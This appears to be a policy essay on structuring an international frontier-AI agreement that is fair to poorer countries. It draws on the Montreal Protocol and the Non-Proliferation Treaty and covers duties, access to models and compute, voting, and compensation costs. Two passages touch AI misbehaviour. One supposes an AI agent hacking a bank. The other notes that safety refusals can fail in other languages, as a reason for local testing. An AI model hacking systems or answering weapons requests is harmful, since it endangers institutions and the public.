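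Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks. His technology envoy had said beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI, so that every country would have some computing power.

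A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
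- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That would help, but none of the four guardrails covers funding or access to computing power, which are the Group of 77's main requests.

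*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that the compact also needs the United States and China. President Trump has dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). In early September, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster made the same gatekeeping complaint as much less powerful countries, accusing the US of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology.

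Malawi and Bangladesh have no seats of their own in the G20, although the African Union has one. If Britain negotiates the compact only in the G20, most poorer countries won't see it until it is finished. Britain could easily show them a draft while it can still be changed, at the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Progress may be slow until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Governments in a crisis might have only days to agree, and would probably use whatever text was ready. Poorer countries therefore have a strong interest in getting their terms into a draft beforehand.

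### How the Montreal Protocol brought poorer countries in

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Rich countries had done most of the damage, but China and India, where few families yet owned a refrigerator, would have had to give up cheap chemicals to help repair it. The treaty dealt with this in several steps.

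1. *Rich countries went first.* The original text required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and later changes made them stop almost entirely by 1996.
2. *Developing countries got a grace period.* Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could make each cut ten years later.
3. *Staying out became expensive.* Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them, with an exception for outsiders that could show they were following the rules anyway.
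4. *Rich countries paid.* China and India still hadn't joined, so in 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It covers the extra cost of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.
5. *Both sides controlled the money.* The fund's committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each side.

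A drafter should also copy a less famous clause, which lets a developing country notify the other members that it can't comply because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived. The treaty's non-compliance procedure then can't be used against that country until the members have met and decided what to do.

Every member of the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty originally covered. But ozone depletion was an easier problem than frontier AI in at least one way, because companies soon had affordable substitutes to sell. No known substitute for a frontier model offers the same benefits without the danger.

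The grace period also had a drawback, because CFC production in China and India grew while rich countries were cutting theirs. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected increase in emissions of one CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China, where production should have ended in 2010.

A grace period for frontier training would be far worse than one for factories. A factory that complied late added a little to the damage, but a single dangerous AI system, trained in a country with ten extra years to comply, could cause the whole catastrophe. Poorer countries can reasonably have extra time to set up a reporting office, but not to stop a dangerous training run.

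### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, deals with a danger more like that of frontier AI, since one violation could kill millions. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, but requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

In return, the other members got two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members to help develop it if they can, taking into account the needs of developing areas. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

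Many developing countries complain that neither promise was kept. The International Atomic Energy Agency funds inspections mostly from compulsory dues, but its technical help depends mostly on voluntary contributions. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in a nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on rules for nuclear sales. Most developing countries had no say in the group, yet it could hold back technology they thought the treaty had promised them. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had built a bomb and never joined the treaty, allowing it to buy technology that some members that had complied with the treaty could not.

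Progress on disarmament disappointed them as well. The world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them Russian or American. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave non-nuclear states some bargaining power, but in 1995 members extended it indefinitely. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed text.

The suppliers had reason to be cautious, because the same reactor can produce electricity or plutonium, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. So a treaty can work reasonably well for decades even when many members feel cheated. I still wouldn't rely on that for AI, because inspectors looking for a hidden data centre will need tips from governments that want the agreement to succeed.

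### Who should have which duties

Differentiated obligations are treaty duties that are lighter, later or subsidised for poorer countries. Basing them on income would be a mistake for AI because China, one of the two main builders of frontier AI, would get the lighter duties. The World Bank still listed it as a middle-income country in 2025.

It would be better to sort countries by what happens on their territory. A country with frontier developers would have to license large training runs, make companies pay for independent tests before release, and let inspectors in. Every other country would have to refuse to host unlicensed runs and report large purchases of AI chips. Malawi could probably do both with a handful of officials, and it would need to, since a country with no duties would be the obvious place for a developer to move.

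This approach needs a threshold for what counts as a large run, and any threshold will go out of date because engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. An amount of computing power that is safely below the threshold today might be enough for a dangerous run in three years, but if officials keep lowering the threshold, it will eventually apply to universities in Nairobi.

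India might also object that a ceiling preserves the American lead. Applying the same ceiling to American companies partly answers this objection, and is easier to defend than the nuclear treaty's division of countries into two classes. But those companies would still have the models they had already trained, so the fairest response is to guarantee India access to those models.

### Access to models and computing power

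An agreement could guarantee that every member can buy any model that has passed the safety tests, on the same terms as everyone else. This would address Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping and be a small burden on developers, since they already want customers.

Computing power is more expensive. One option is the regional pools proposed in Bridgetown, and another is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) includes an essay on what such an international laboratory might address. A civil society proposal described by CADE would link a central hub to research centres around the world and give researchers from developing countries access.

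Article IV shows how a promise of access can fail if suppliers alone decide who is trustworthy, since they can then refuse anyone. The agreement should therefore list the permitted reasons for refusal and let the refused country appeal to a panel that the suppliers don't control. The problem is harder with computing power, because chips that run a tutoring service can also train a model. A regional pool of computing power would need inspections, and African governments that want sovereign data centres may resent inspectors who answer to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors from the region, trained to a common standard, would be easier to accept.

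Access can also turn into dependence. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries could become reliant on foreign AI trained on their own national data. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that at the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency. She wants this to be a condition of sale. Buyers also need protection against a supplier switching off a hospital's software during a trade dispute.

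### Sharing information about incidents

Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Her government could claim that money only if it knew whose agent had done it. A duty to report serious incidents and near misses would help and is probably the easiest term to agree on. Guterres, Burnham and the Finnish and Norwegian leaders all want something like it.

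Warnings are of little use to a country with nobody to read them, so half of the first year's funding could reasonably go to incident response teams, starting with the low-income countries that have none. Komaitis argues for building many independent centres of expertise and connecting them, the way different organisations run different parts of the internet. That seems to suit poorer countries better than a single overseer in Geneva or London, because some of the expertise would be local.

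Poorer countries could contribute too, by testing models for safety. According to allAfrica, AI models perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles and can be less safe in them, and a brief from the UN's scientific panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages. A model that refuses to help make a weapon when asked in English may be more likely to help when asked in another language, and testers in Lilongwe could discover this sooner than testers in California.

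Publishing too much would be dangerous, because criminals could copy the attack from a detailed report of how an AI system broke into a bank. The agreement could require developers to warn the affected governments within a day or two and publish the details once the security flaw is fixed. Developers will still be tempted to call an incident minor, so an outside body should be able to demand their records.

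### Voting and review dates

If every country had one vote, states with no frontier developers could outvote the two countries that matter most, so neither would join. If only those two voted, the agreement would fail most of the legitimacy tests in the previous section. The Montreal rule is a sensible compromise. Major decisions would need the support of two-thirds of all members, including a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the rest.

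This gives the first group a great deal of power. If it contains only the United States and China, a majority of two is two, so each has a veto. I don't see a way around that, because either could leave. But the rest would also have a veto, which they wouldn't have under a two-country council.

Emergencies need a faster procedure. A small council could tighten the limits immediately, and its decision would expire after perhaps 90 days unless the full membership confirmed it. The council might abuse this power by declaring one emergency after another, so the agreement should bar it from renewing the same measure without a vote of the full membership.

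A fixed review date helps protect poorer countries from a pause that never ends. Members of the Montreal Protocol review the science at least every four years and can adjust existing cuts without a new treaty. AI changes much faster, so a review every year or two would be more suitable. It is harder to decide whether the limits should lapse or continue if a review ends in deadlock. One stubborn government could end them when the danger is greatest if they lapse by default, or keep them forever if they continue by default.

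I think the limits should continue, because an extra year of delay is easier to repair than a catastrophe. The richer members' payments to the fund could rise by a set amount for every year of deadlock, to give them a reason to negotiate. They might refuse to sign such a clause, but even a weaker version, with a public vote and written reasons from each government, would be better than the open-ended extension of 1995.

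### How much compensation would cost

Suppose a limit on frontier training cost Kenya 2% of its GDP. Kenya's GDP is about $2,200 per person, so the loss would be about $44 each, or roughly $2.4 billion a year for 55 million people. Compensating Kenya alone for two years would cost about as much as the Multilateral Fund has spent on all developing countries since 1991, which is very roughly $5 billion.

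India has 1.45 billion people and a GDP of about $2,700 per person, so 2% of its GDP is about $78 billion a year, more than a third of all the foreign aid that rich countries give. No parliament is likely to approve compensation on that scale. If the true cost were anywhere near 2%, a drafter could not honestly promise full compensation.

A limit on frontier training would probably cost Kenya much less than 2% a year. The International Monetary Fund estimates, according to Dunya News, that AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade under the right conditions. If that gain builds up steadily from zero, it averages about 2% over the ten years. The limit would therefore have to eliminate the entire gain from AI to cost Kenya 2% a year.

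It wouldn't do that, because existing models would stay in use. Companies could keep making today's maths tutors and crop advisers cheaper and better in Swahili, and some of the chips that would have trained new models could run old ones for more people. Poorer countries also tend to adopt new technology later, so people in Kisumu might hardly notice a two-year pause at the frontier. The table shows how much Kenya would lose if the limit removed different shares of that average gain.

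| Share of the gain from AI lost | Share of GDP | Per Kenyan, per year | Kenya, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | $44 | $2.4 billion |
| A quarter | 0.5% | $11 | $605 million |
| A twentieth | 0.1% | $2.20 | $121 million |

For a short limit, something between the last two rows seems more plausible to me than the first, but this is a guess. A long limit would cost more each year. Companies often use a large model to help train small, cheap ones, so a ceiling on the largest models would eventually slow progress on the cheap ones too.

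The IMF's figure could also be far too low. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade. A century of 2% annual growth makes people about seven times richer, and losing even a small part of that gain would cost them much more than $44. But the Bank says countries must first fix the gaps in their electricity, internet connections and skills. A limit on frontier training does not widen those gaps, and closing them would make existing models more useful straight away.

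The fund should pay for specific things that poorer countries lack, because no one can work out how much GDP each has lost. Governments could raise the money with a levy on AI chips. A 1% levy would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of sales. Sellers would pass some of the cost on to buyers, so small purchases by schools and clinics should be exempt. Contributions should be compulsory, to avoid the problem with the nuclear treaty, whose members must pay for inspections but can choose whether to fund development. As with the ozone treaty, a country that doesn't receive the promised money should be able to suspend its reporting duties, but it should still have to refuse dangerous training runs.

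Even half a percent of GDP is a large sum compared with the Multilateral Fund. In Kenya, $605 million a year would connect about 600,000 homes to the grid annually if each connection costs $1,000.
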